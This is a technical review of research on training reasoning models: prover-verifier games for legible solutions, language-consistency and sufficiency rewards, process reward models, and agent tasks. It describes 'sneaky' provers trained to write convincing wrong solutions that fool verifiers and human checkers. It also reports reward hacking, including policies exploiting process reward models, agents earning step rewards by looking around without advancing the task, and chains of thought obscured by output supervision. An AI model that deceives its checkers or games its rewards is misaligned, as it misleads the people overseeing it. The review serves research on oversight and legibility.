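The best evidence from human readers comes from Kirchner and colleagues (2024), who trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, at first rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. In 45-second checks, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the heavily trained model as on those from less trained models.

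To reverse this, the team set up a game between two models. The prover writes solutions. The verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, scores how likely each one is to be right. The prompt assigns the prover a role. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Each round has three steps:

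1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using samples from the initial prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A fresh copy of the initial prover trains against that verifier in both roles.
3. The new prover's solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the verifier's training data for the next round.

A trick that works in one round should therefore fail in the next. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 contains an arithmetic error, 5 × 9 = 36. One from round 3 has correct arithmetic but multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75.

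The reward depends on the verifier's score minus the batch average. If this difference is zero or negative, the reward is −1. If it is positive, the reward is the difference when the solution suits the role and the negative of the difference when it doesn't. The table applies this rule to invented scores that average 0. The last column shows an alternative the team tried, a correctness gate. The gate gives the verifier's score if the solution suits the role and −2 otherwise.

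| Solution | Verifier's score | Helpful role | Sneaky role | Helpful role, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In the helpful role, the main rule ranks a convincing wrong solution above an unconvincing right one. The gate never does this, yet it worked less well. Under the gate, the two roles developed distinct styles that a very small classifier could tell apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style rather than detect errors. Under the main rule, the same kind of classifier had accuracy close to chance by the last round. The team didn't test the gated solutions on people.

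After the last round of the main version, contractors could check the helpful solutions about as well as those of the initial model. However, the method achieved only half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the method and 80% for training on correctness alone, which would mean that the model started at about 40%.

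One weakness of the human results is that the labels appear to come from the final answers, although the instructions asked contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected trace B for its two sign errors would then have counted as wrong. The sample task in the paper has a milder version of this problem. Its solution reaches the correct total of 260 pounds, but it says that a pink frog "is a green toad" when the two only weigh the same.

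The paper's abstract also reports that people got worse at checking sneaky solutions as training went on. That finding comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The same pilot found no significant improvement in human checking when the prover's only reward was the verifier's score.

The verifier's size also matters. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable, and one printed solution is mostly stock phrases about "useful concepts" and "useful notations". With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues hadn't tuned the settings for each size, but the pattern makes sense, because a capable verifier can check a solution without the help that a person with 45 seconds needs.

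### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the loss of accuracy, because they had required the model to use one text for both its working and its explanation. Kim and Lee separated the two. They trained Llama-2-7B to solve problems, froze it, and trained a second copy to rewrite its solutions for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. This translator must keep the solver's answer. A convincing rewrite earns reward if that answer is right and loses reward if it is wrong.

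On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, a difference of one problem. An ordinary prover-verifier game scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this baseline had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain why it lost far more accuracy than Kirchner and colleagues' prover did. They didn't test the translations on people, and they say only that the text generally became shorter and more structured.

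Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it preserves the answer, and 99.8% of translations did. This is much weaker than the usual meaning. A translator could turn a lucky guess into a tidy derivation, and the reader would be checking reasoning the solver never used. The translation may still be a good proof, but it can't show how the solver got its answer.

### Keeping a trace in one language

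*DeepSeek-R1* rewards a much narrower kind of legibility, the share of words in the target language. To reduce R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese, DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples written in a conversational style, then added this reward during reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek adds this language reward to the others without gating it on correctness. If a right answer earns 1, a right answer whose trace is half in English gets 1.5, and a wrong answer whose trace is entirely in English gets 1, so the language reward can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. Padding the trace can raise a sum of step scores without limit, but it can't raise the language reward above 1, because that reward is a proportion.

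DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The model's language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Adding the reward left mathematics scores comparable and coding scores slightly lower. This comparison isolates the effect of the language reward well, but it doesn't show how much of R1's overall readability came from the conversational examples.

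A language-consistency reward may reduce accuracy more in languages in which the model reasons less well. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in the language of the question. Removing the language-consistency reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English, so users who didn't read English might have been unable to follow its reasoning traces.

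Besides mixing languages, R1-Zero came to use five to seven times as many words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" during training, by DeepSeek's count. Its traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, which may account for some of the increase. Readers still have more changes of direction to follow, and a language reward doesn't address this.

### Unreadable traces in released models

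If outcome rewards tend to make traces unreadable, the effect might appear in released models. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that the open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces before giving a coherent final answer. Traces from Claude models were more legible.

The result for R1 has not held up. The LessWrong post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the experiment with R1 hosted by a different company. Both versions used 100 graduate-level science questions, three attempts at each, and GPT-4o as the judge.

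| Result for R1 | Original host | Different host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

The higher accuracy suggests that the original host was running a damaged or badly configured copy of the model. Jose agreed that the R1 results were contaminated and acknowledged that the judge had given high illegibility scores to some traces that were only hard to follow. The new results agree much better with the 99.2% that R1 scored on Emmons and colleagues' legibility rubric. The repeat didn't cover R1-Zero or QwQ. Jose thought the QwQ results were less likely to depend on the host, but wasn't very confident.

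Some reasoning traces still contain strange text, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3, quoted in a comment on another LessWrong post, *The unintelligibility is ours*. The commenter suggests that o3's writing drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person. This is plausible, but such examples come from finished models that differ in many ways besides their rewards. In Sivakumaran and colleagues' controlled experiment, training on correctness alone lowered rubric legibility by only about two points.

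### Rewarding a trace that another model can use

The closest thing to a hybrid scheme with a legibility test comes from Yu and colleagues, who added a score for sufficiency to the outcome reward. The score is 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer from the trace with and without the question, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is

R = o + α × sufficiency, with α = 1 in the best setting

This is a weighted sum without a gate, so it rewards wrong answers that have clear traces. Trace D, which is consistent but starts from the wrong denominator, could lead the reader to −14 both times and so earn 0 + 1 = 1. A right answer with an unusable trace would earn the same reward, 1 + 0 = 1. Even so, accuracy stayed about level with outcome-only training, while sufficiency rose.

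A policy could exploit this reward by copying the question into its trace, because the reader would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and sufficiency still improved. Training on sufficiency generally made the model's answers depend more on its traces, and training for that dependence generally improved sufficiency. The main limitation is that the reader, GPT-4o-mini, is probably more capable than the 3-billion-parameter policy, so a trace it can use may still leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

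Supervised fine-tuning on good examples before reinforcement learning also had a large effect. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which outcome-only training had left both measures near zero, and had o3-mini write explanations as if for a student. Fine-tuning on these raised final sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65 with 64 examples and about 0.75 with 512. Final accuracy was roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% without any. Some of the accuracy gain is probably distillation, since a stronger model wrote the examples. But the reward during reinforcement learning was the same in every run, so it can't explain the differences in sufficiency. As with R1, the text a model is trained to imitate before reinforcement learning may matter as much for legibility as the later reward.

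### Does a process reward make traces legible?

Studies of PRM-based schemes almost never test whether rewarding good steps also makes them readable. They usually measure whether the steps are valid, as Ye and colleagues did. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the weight of a gated process reward from 0 to 1 and measured how often a model got both the answer and the steps right. With no process reward, performance on abductive problems, which require inferring an explanation from observations, fell below that of the pretrained model. A weight of 0.2 was enough to restore it. This is evidence about sound reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the traces became easier to follow.

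*Thyme* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about images, comes closer to rewarding readable text. When an answer was correct, a 72-billion-parameter judge scored the quality of the text and the logic of the reasoning. Adding this reward lowered benchmark performance. The comparison did not measure readability, so it is unclear whether the reward made the traces clearer.

Process rewards can also make traces longer. Palandye and colleagues warn that step-level feedback can produce unnecessarily long reasoning unless something limits the length of the whole trace, and their own process-only policy duplicated steps. Longer traces can still be useful to a reader, since the small models in Roytburg and colleagues' study tended to get more help from them. But the scores from the PRM they tested barely predicted which traces would help, so training a policy on those scores would do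 little to encourage useful additions.

A scorer may be rewarding a particular style. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed the question from the input of several reward models and found that they selected solutions almost as well without it. Shuffling the questions hurt their selection much more, so the models do use the question when they have one. Still, much of the score seems to depend on whether the solution is internally consistent. Trace D would do well by that standard, because its only fault is that it doesn't match the question. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* discusses the finding that a reward for how reasoning looks can change its appearance without changing the model's behaviour.

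Some schemes deliberately teach a style of reasoning. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) rewards a policy for structuring its reasoning the way a teacher model does. During training, accuracy and similarity to the teacher rose, and the steps became more structured. Whether this makes the traces easier to read depends on how readable the teacher's traces are.

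Even training for checkability produces a recognisable style. In OpenAI's published examples, the initial model finds the age of Shawna's father in two short steps. After five rounds of training, the helpful prover states each calculation before doing it, restates the relevant fact from the problem, and repeats the answer at the end. This may help a very small verifier, and contractors could evidently follow it, but many readers would prefer the two-step version.

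## Why gains shrink with larger models

Two hybrid schemes, PROF and VeriGate, added less accuracy to a policy with 7 billion parameters than to one with 1.5 billion. With the better version of PROF at each size, Ye and colleagues gained 3.0 points over outcome-only GRPO on the smaller policy and 1.8 on the larger. For VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues' reported scores give average gains of 3.0 and 1.6 points. The evidence that gains shrink with size is thin, and a 2026 study that went up to 14 billion parameters found the opposite. If gains did keep shrinking at larger sizes, process rewards would soon add almost nothing.

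### Gains at different sizes

These are the gains over outcome-only training, in points, for schemes that researchers tested on two or more sizes of the same model.

| Scheme | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| PROF-POS | +3.0 (1.5B) | +0.7 (7B) |
| PROF-BOTH | +2.4 (1.5B) | +1.8 (7B) |
| VeriGate | +3.0 (1.5B) | +1.6 (7B) |
| Rewarding the correct openings of wrong answers | +1.7 (4B) | +1.4 (8B) |
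| Clip and Delta, greedy (mean of three pairs) | +0.7 (1.5B) | +0.1 (7B) |
| Clip and Delta, sampled (mean of three pairs) | +1.1 (1.5B) | +1.3 (7B) |
| PURE, PRM and verifier together | +2.7 (1.5B) | +5.0 (7B) |
| PAPO | +3.3 (3B) | +5.0 (7B), +5.5 (14B) |

Each gain is the difference between two training runs, so comparing gains at two model sizes involves four runs. If scores vary between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the change in gain has a standard deviation of 3.0 points. With the smaller spread that Tan and colleagues measured for PAPO at 7 billion parameters, that standard deviation would be about 1.3 points. PROF's best gain fell by 1.2 points and VeriGate's by 1.4, so either decline could be due to chance.

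VeriGate's decline also depends on one small test, AMC. Without AMC, its average gain is 1.1 points for the smaller policy and 1.2 for the larger. Without AMC or AIME, the gains are 1.4 and 0.7. PROF-POS has the steepest fall in the table, but its average for the larger policy may contain a copying error.

PAPO is the strongest evidence against a general decline in gains with model size, because Tan and colleagues tested three sizes with three seeds each on 674 problems. Their judge has 20 billion parameters and is given a reference solution, so it probably kept an advantage over the policy at every size.

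PROF's gain was especially large on problems that the untrained policy never solved, so a larger policy might gain as much as a smaller one if its problems were hard enough. Difficulty doesn't explain very well why PROF's own gain shrank with the larger policy, though, since the two untrained policies averaged 19.5% and 23.4% and so probably faced a similar mix of easy and hard problems.

### Less sparse outcome rewards

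VeriGate's gain fell by almost half with the larger policy, and a drop in the number of groups in which every answer is wrong can't account for this. Those groups give VeriGate its chances to help, and a stronger policy should have fewer of them, but size made little difference in Agrawal and colleagues' measurements. Before training, the larger policy got every sampled answer wrong on 41.7% of MATH problems, against 45.6% for the smaller one, which left VeriGate about 9% fewer groups to work with. The gap on DAPO-MATH was similar.

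The figures for the larger policy are odd, though. After one epoch of GRPO, it got every answer wrong on 39.3% of the MATH training problems, yet the trained policy's error rate on MATH-500 was only 38.3%. If the two sets are about equally hard, nearly every mistake must have come from a problem the policy never solves. A short token limit or an overly strict answer checker could cause this by making some problems impossible for a policy of any size.

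A stronger policy also produces more groups in which every answer is right, where the outcome reward is as uninformative as when every answer is wrong. With eight traces per problem, 43% of groups are all right at a success rate of 90%, the same share that are all wrong at 10%. VeriGate does not use all-right groups, while PAPO ranks the traces within them. VeriGate's gain should therefore shrink as policies improve, while PAPO's should hold up or grow, which matches the table. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but the relationship between model size and gain may differ between schemes.

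### Less room for improvement on benchmarks

Gains shrink partly because the larger model makes fewer errors to begin with. On MATH-500, the outcome-only policy got 29.7% of answers wrong with the smaller model and 18.4% with the larger. PROF-BOTH improved on these results by 2.9 and 1.5 points, removing about 10% and 8% of the errors. Across all five benchmarks, it removed 3.8% of errors for the smaller model and 3.6% for the larger, so by this measure its effect hardly shrank.

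VeriGate's effect still shrinks, from 4.0% of the errors to 2.8%. The larger policy scored 92.33% on GSM8K both with outcome rewards alone and with VeriGate.

### When the policy catches up with the PRM

PROF and VeriGate used the same 7-billion-parameter PRM for both policies. It was nearly five times the size of the smaller policy but no bigger than the larger one. If part of a hybrid scheme's gain comes from distillation, that part should shrink as the gap between the policy and the PRM narrows.

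Outcome training may itself teach a policy to judge steps. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which a judge must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on error-free ones, so a judge that approves everything scores 0. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a small judge without step labels and tests it on the same benchmark.

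| Model | Labels used to train it as a judge | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | Monte Carlo | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and a language-model judge | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and a language-model judge | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 83.5 |
| QwQ-32B | none | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none | 60.3 |
| The same, after Fan and colleagues' training | final answers only | 85.2 |

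DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B beat every trained PRM in Feng and colleagues' tests. The comparison is uneven because these two models write out their reasoning before judging, while the PRMs score each step directly. Feng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on final answers, and its F1 rose along with its accuracy, often faster at first. Some of that early rise may just be the model learning to follow the judging instructions.

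The models also judged solutions more accurately on problems they could solve themselves. R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly on problems it could solve and 69% on those it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 73% and 31%. Difficult problems may be harder both to solve and to judge, but either way, a scorer is least reliable on the problems where the policy most needs improvement.

Strong policies also gained little when a PRM selected their answers. Feng and colleagues had R1 and QwQ-32B each write 64 answers to every problem from three competitions, then had the 72-billion-parameter PRM choose one answer per problem. Its choices scored the same as a majority vote for both models on all three tests. On the 2025 AIME, each model found the right answer at least once for 28 of the 30 problems, but the PRM and the majority vote each selected it for only 23. When the models scored their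 own answers, QwQ-32B got 24 right and R1 got 25.

These models judged their own answers poorly on the hardest problems. On the 12 problems listed for QwQ-32B, 2.3% of all its answers were right, compared with 3.4% of the answers it approved. On a separate list of 14 problems for R1, 12% of all answers were right, compared with 18% of those it approved. Approval therefore barely raised the odds that an answer was right, so a better judge would still help.

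Fan and colleagues' result suggests that such a judge needn't be large. Their model reads a solution, writes its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The GRPO reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, with no reward for the step labels. Training on 3,200 solutions raised F1 from 60.3 to 85.2, because checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome. The paper gives a lower bound on how much the reasoning must reveal about the correctness of the steps:

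information about steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to wrong predictions − uncertainty that remains once the step labels are known

Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the correct step labels would reduce that to 0.1 bits. If the judge's predictions are wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits and the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If they are wrong 25% of the time, this lower bound drops to 0.09 bits. It also drops if the judge can guess the outcome from a superficial feature before it reasons.

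It is unclear whether a better scorer would restore the gains for larger policies. When Ye and colleagues ran PROF with a smaller PRM, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored only 0.7 points lower, which could be noise, even though that PRM's F1 on ProcessBench is 36.4, half that of the usual one. HERO also gained little from a much larger reward model, whereas PAPO gained 3.4 points from a larger judge with a finer scale.

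### PRM accuracy on hard problems

PRMs find errors less reliably as problems get harder, and the size of the drop depends heavily on how researchers labelled the training data. The first three rows of the table show F1 scores from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of labelling methods, and the last row shows scores for the 7-billion-parameter PRM they released.

| Step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
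|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 860,000 samples | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Language-model judge, 860,000 samples | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human, 264,000 samples | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Released PRM | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

Of the first three PRMs, the one trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best on grade-school problems and the worst on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, it found the first wrong step in 13% of flawed solutions and approved only 41% of correct ones. The human labels covered only MATH problems, but the PRM trained on them generalized better to the two harder sets. Even the released PRM located the error in 72% of flawed GSM8K solutions but only 55% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

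Best-of-N tests hide these differences. When the first three PRMs were used to choose among eight solutions, the one with Monte Carlo labels had the highest average accuracy, at 65.9%, and the one with human labels had the lowest, at 64.9%. Majority voting beat all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test counts a right answer as a success even if the reasoning is flawed, so it can favour a PRM that overlooks errors.

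A larger policy doesn't necessarily train on harder problems, since researchers often use the same problem set for larger and smaller policies. VeriGate is more exposed to harder problems, because the ones that a stronger policy still fails completely are the hardest in the set. Agrawal and colleagues found low PRM scores for many correct answers on DAPO-MATH, but this may partly reflect solution length, because they multiplied the step scores and longer solutions therefore tend to score lower.

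PRM errors on hard problems also make it less likely that accurate PRM scores explain PROF's large gains there.

### Long training runs and DeepSeek's experience

As training goes on, a policy's traces look less like the data its PRM was trained on. Cui and colleagues' frozen PRM became steadily less accurate for this reason. Long reasoning traces may make the problem worse. In initial experiments, Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first wrong one from their PRM's training data. This removes all examples of a model correcting its own mistake, which reasoning models often do.

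DeepSeek trained at a much larger scale than most hybrid experiments. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 10,400 training steps for R1-Zero, with traces of up to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. In PURE's PRM-only run, the policy began to exploit the PRM after about 270 steps. A PRM that works for a few hundred steps could still fail in a run as long as DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's original 2025 report listed process rewards among its failed early attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, summarises its reasons:

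- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".
- The reward model needs retraining, which complicates the whole process.

The first two of these reasons are about the range of tasks, and the last two become more serious in longer runs. None is about the size of the policy itself. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety when it trained R1. In the second reinforcement-learning stage, it added the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

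R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. A large model can evidently improve a great deal without process rewards. But DeepSeek published no matching run with a hybrid reward, so the result doesn't rule out a further gain from a process reward. Released models can also use process checks in training through filtering, as Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 did.

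### Does outcome supervision need more data?

A theoretical result is sometimes relevant to this debate because it appears to make step labels unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed set of N traces, each labelled only with its total reward. A learner chooses step rewards whose sums best fit those totals, then uses them to estimate how well some new policy would do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of that estimate is at most a constant times

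H^1.5 × √(C × log(|R| ÷ δ) ÷ N)

where H is the number of steps and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given action in a given state and how often the policy that produced the data did so.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. This is surprising because errors in the step rewards could cancel. A learner might overrate one step by 0.3 and underrate the next by 0.3, and the total would still be right. But if other traces reach or leave the state between those steps by a different route, the error will show up in their totals.

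Because N is under the square root, cancelling the H^1.5 factor takes up to H³ times as much data, or 4,096 times as much for sixteen steps. The amount actually needed may be much lower.

The theorem also assumes that the total reward is a sum of step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that C is small. The last assumption is doubtful for language models. When the state is the entire text so far, different traces rarely share a state, so coverage depends on whole traces, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of sixteen steps, it is 65,536 times as likely to write the full trace.

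The theorem's step rewards only divide up the total reward, without measuring whether each step is valid. Trace B's step rewards would still have to add up to a full reward, even though the trace contains two errors that cancel out. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether step labels reduce the trace error rate.

Reinforcement learning also differs from the theorem's setting because the policy generates new data as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm learns efficiently from outcome rewards when coverage is good. But they construct a two-step problem in which outcome rewards require a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, the number of features in the reward function, while step rewards require only about d². This is a worst case, and language-model training may be very different.

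Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. For example, GRPO can't learn from a group of responses that all get the same reward, and this limit affects policies of every size. Neither paper's bounds include policy size, so the theory gives no direct reason to expect gains to shrink as models grow.

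## Results outside mathematics with checkable answers

Most hybrid studies use mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so their gains might not carry over to other tasks. On one set of logic puzzles, every process reward that researchers tried failed. But a process reward added more than 20 points on simulated household tasks, and a gated reward helped about as much in programming as in mathematics. Process reward models (PRMs) trained on mathematics carry over badly to other tasks.

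### Programming

*ReCode* trains Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with a correctness gate. The policy gets 1 point for correct formatting, 1 point if its code passes every test and, only in that case, up to 1 more for its reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scores the reasoning as a whole. This reward model was trained on pairs from a 32-billion-parameter model, which wrote reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a version with subtle flaws.

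Outcome-only training averaged 54.9% over nine scores from four benchmarks, and the gated reward averaged 58.5%. Almost half of the 3.6-point gain comes from the easy and medium problems of LiveCodeBench, where, judging by the scores, the model trained with the gated reward solved only seven more problems. On the full BigCodeBench, a much larger test, the gain was 2.0 points.

The same reward model also helped in mathematics, where a different 7-billion-parameter policy's average score rose from 48.0% to 51.5%. This gain is no more certain than the one in programming, because the MATH-500 score didn't change and most of the rise came from two AIME problems. The two results don't suggest that the scheme works worse in programming than in mathematics.

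The gate seems to matter here. Without it, a wrong program with perfect reasoning earns 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, as much as a right program with worthless reasoning. In training without the gate, the process reward came close to its maximum within 50 steps while accuracy on LiveCodeBench stalled. A softer gate, which multiplied the process reward by the share of tests passed, did better than no gate but worse than the strict one.

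The scorer was weak. In 219 hand-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, it identified the sound reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and 50% for guessing. A control with shuffled scores would be especially useful here.

Tests can also give partial credit without a judge. One rule in the paper gives a reward of 1 for passing, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. After 400 steps, the model trained with this rule scored 24.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 25.3% for the gated reward and 27.1% for the two together. The gated reward led to only two more solved problems than the rule, and combining them added another three, so most of the benefit might come from compiling and testing the code alone.

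### Household tasks and web shopping

An agent acts in an environment instead of writing a solution, and *AgentPRM* (2025) argues that its actions have no clear-cut correctness, so a scorer should judge them by progress towards the goal. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, do this without training a PRM. Their method, DM-PRM, sends the log of each attempt to a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. For every step, the question is whether that step made progress. The step's advantage is then

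A = GRPO advantage + w × (p − mean of p) ÷ max(standard deviation of p, 0.1)

where p is the probability of "yes", w is a weight, and the mean and standard deviation cover all steps of all attempts at the task. The floor of 0.1 limits the effect of tiny differences. In the earlier example with scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88, it would reduce the last advantage from −1.73 to −0.15.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on two simulations. In ALFWorld, the agent has up to 50 steps to complete a household task such as putting a hot cup in a cabinet. In WebShop, it has up to 15 steps to buy a product that matches a description. GiGPO, the other method in the table, also credits individual steps, but it computes that credit from outcomes alone, by comparing attempts that pass through the same state.

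| Method | ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with step scores | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with step scores | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |

The gains over GRPO are far larger than the variation between runs. On familiar rooms the gain is 23.7 points, while the standard deviation across each method's three runs is about 3.5. A weak baseline explains little of the gains. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 72.8% on ALFWorld and 56.8% on WebShop for GRPO with the same model. Using those scores as the baseline would reduce the ALFWorld gain by about 6 points and would not reduce the WebShop gain.

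However, GiGPO gets 20.0 of those 23.7 points without a process scorer. GRPO therefore falls short on ALFWorld mostly because it doesn't credit individual steps, and outcome rewards can provide that credit when attempts revisit the same states. Adding the scorer to GiGPO gains about 5 to 7 points on ALFWorld and 3.5 on WebShop, though the WebShop gain is within the spread between runs.

The scorer had an early advantage because it provided a signal even when every attempt failed. In the first round of training, this happened in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups, and GRPO got no signal about the task from those groups. Many of the failed attempts still contained useful moves, such as opening a fridge or picking up the right object, and the scorer rated these well above moves that did nothing.

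Step scores don't always help. Fan and colleagues replaced the scorer with a rule that gave 0 to any step that was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier one, and 1 to every other step. After 60 updates, the agent succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% with the scorer. The policy had learned to look around, check its inventory and examine things, which scored 1 without advancing the task. Each condition had only one run, but the gaps are very large.

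On WebShop, comparing each step's score with the average for all steps rewarded searching and penalized buying. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases averaged 0.08, while its searches averaged 0.46 and all steps together averaged 0.20. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts within three updates.

To fix this, Fan and colleagues compared each step only with steps of the same kind. Suppose a purchase scores 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Against all steps, whose mean is 0.20, it gets (0.15 − 0.20) ÷ 0.2 = −0.25, but against other purchases, whose mean is 0.08, it gets (0.15 − 0.08) ÷ 0.2 = +0.35. Fan and colleagues also cut the weight from 1 to 0.3 on WebShop. They chose both settings in pilot runs, so the method needs more adjustment to each environment than its description as "general-purpose" suggests.

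The 13.1-point gain on WebShop also depends on familiar goals, since 91% of test goals in the standard set-up occur in training. On goals that the agent never trained on, success rose by 7.8 points, from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run per method. The size and training data of the commercial scorer are unknown, so some of the gain on both tasks may come from distillation into a very small policy.

### Questions that require searching

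A retrieval agent answers questions by searching a collection of documents, often several times. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, train one with a method called ReasonRAG. GPT-4o explores many sequences of queries, extracts and answers for each question. The value of a partial sequence is the average, over its simulated completions, of

answer score × α^(number of steps)

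where α is at most 1, so that shorter routes earn more. With α = 0.9, a correct answer after three steps is worth 0.73 and one after five steps 0.59. The policy then learns from 13,289 pairs of alternative steps through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better step of each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

Zhang and colleagues report that ReasonRAG, which is trained with process rewards, beats Search-R1, which is trained on final answers, with far fewer training questions. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) evaluated both and found that ReasonRAG averaged 32.6% exact matches and Search-R1 32.0%. ReasonRAG trailed on three of the five tests. Its largest lead on a large test, 4.9 points, was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which supplied some of ReasonRAG's training questions. GPT-4o also generated ReasonRAG's training data, so even the small average lead isn't evidence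 that process rewards work better than outcome rewards.

ReasonRAG's step values come entirely from final answers, which means that a poor search followed by a lucky answer gets full credit. Kim and colleagues add a PRM that checks whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it. They trained this 8-billion-parameter PRM on labels from the larger QwQ-32B. To rank two alternative steps, they use

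V = average value of what follows + α × PRM verdict

where the verdict is 0 or 1 and α is here the weight of the verdict. With α = 0.5, a rejected step whose continuations average 0.6 gets 0.6, and an approved step whose continuations average 0.4 gets 0.9. The approved step becomes the preferred one in the pair. The policy never receives the PRM's score as a reward, so the method has some of the protection of a process filter.

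Removing the PRM and keeping the rest lowered average exact match from 34.5% to 32.7%. The PRM's 1.8-point gain is modest but fairly consistent, with about 2 to 3 points on four tests and 0.2 on the fifth. This comparison measures the effect of the process signal better than the 2.5-point lead over Search-R1 does, because Search-R1 trained on different questions with a different algorithm. At 3 billion parameters, the lead over Search-R1 was 4.8 points, but the smaller policy had first been trained to imitate the 7-billion-parameter one.

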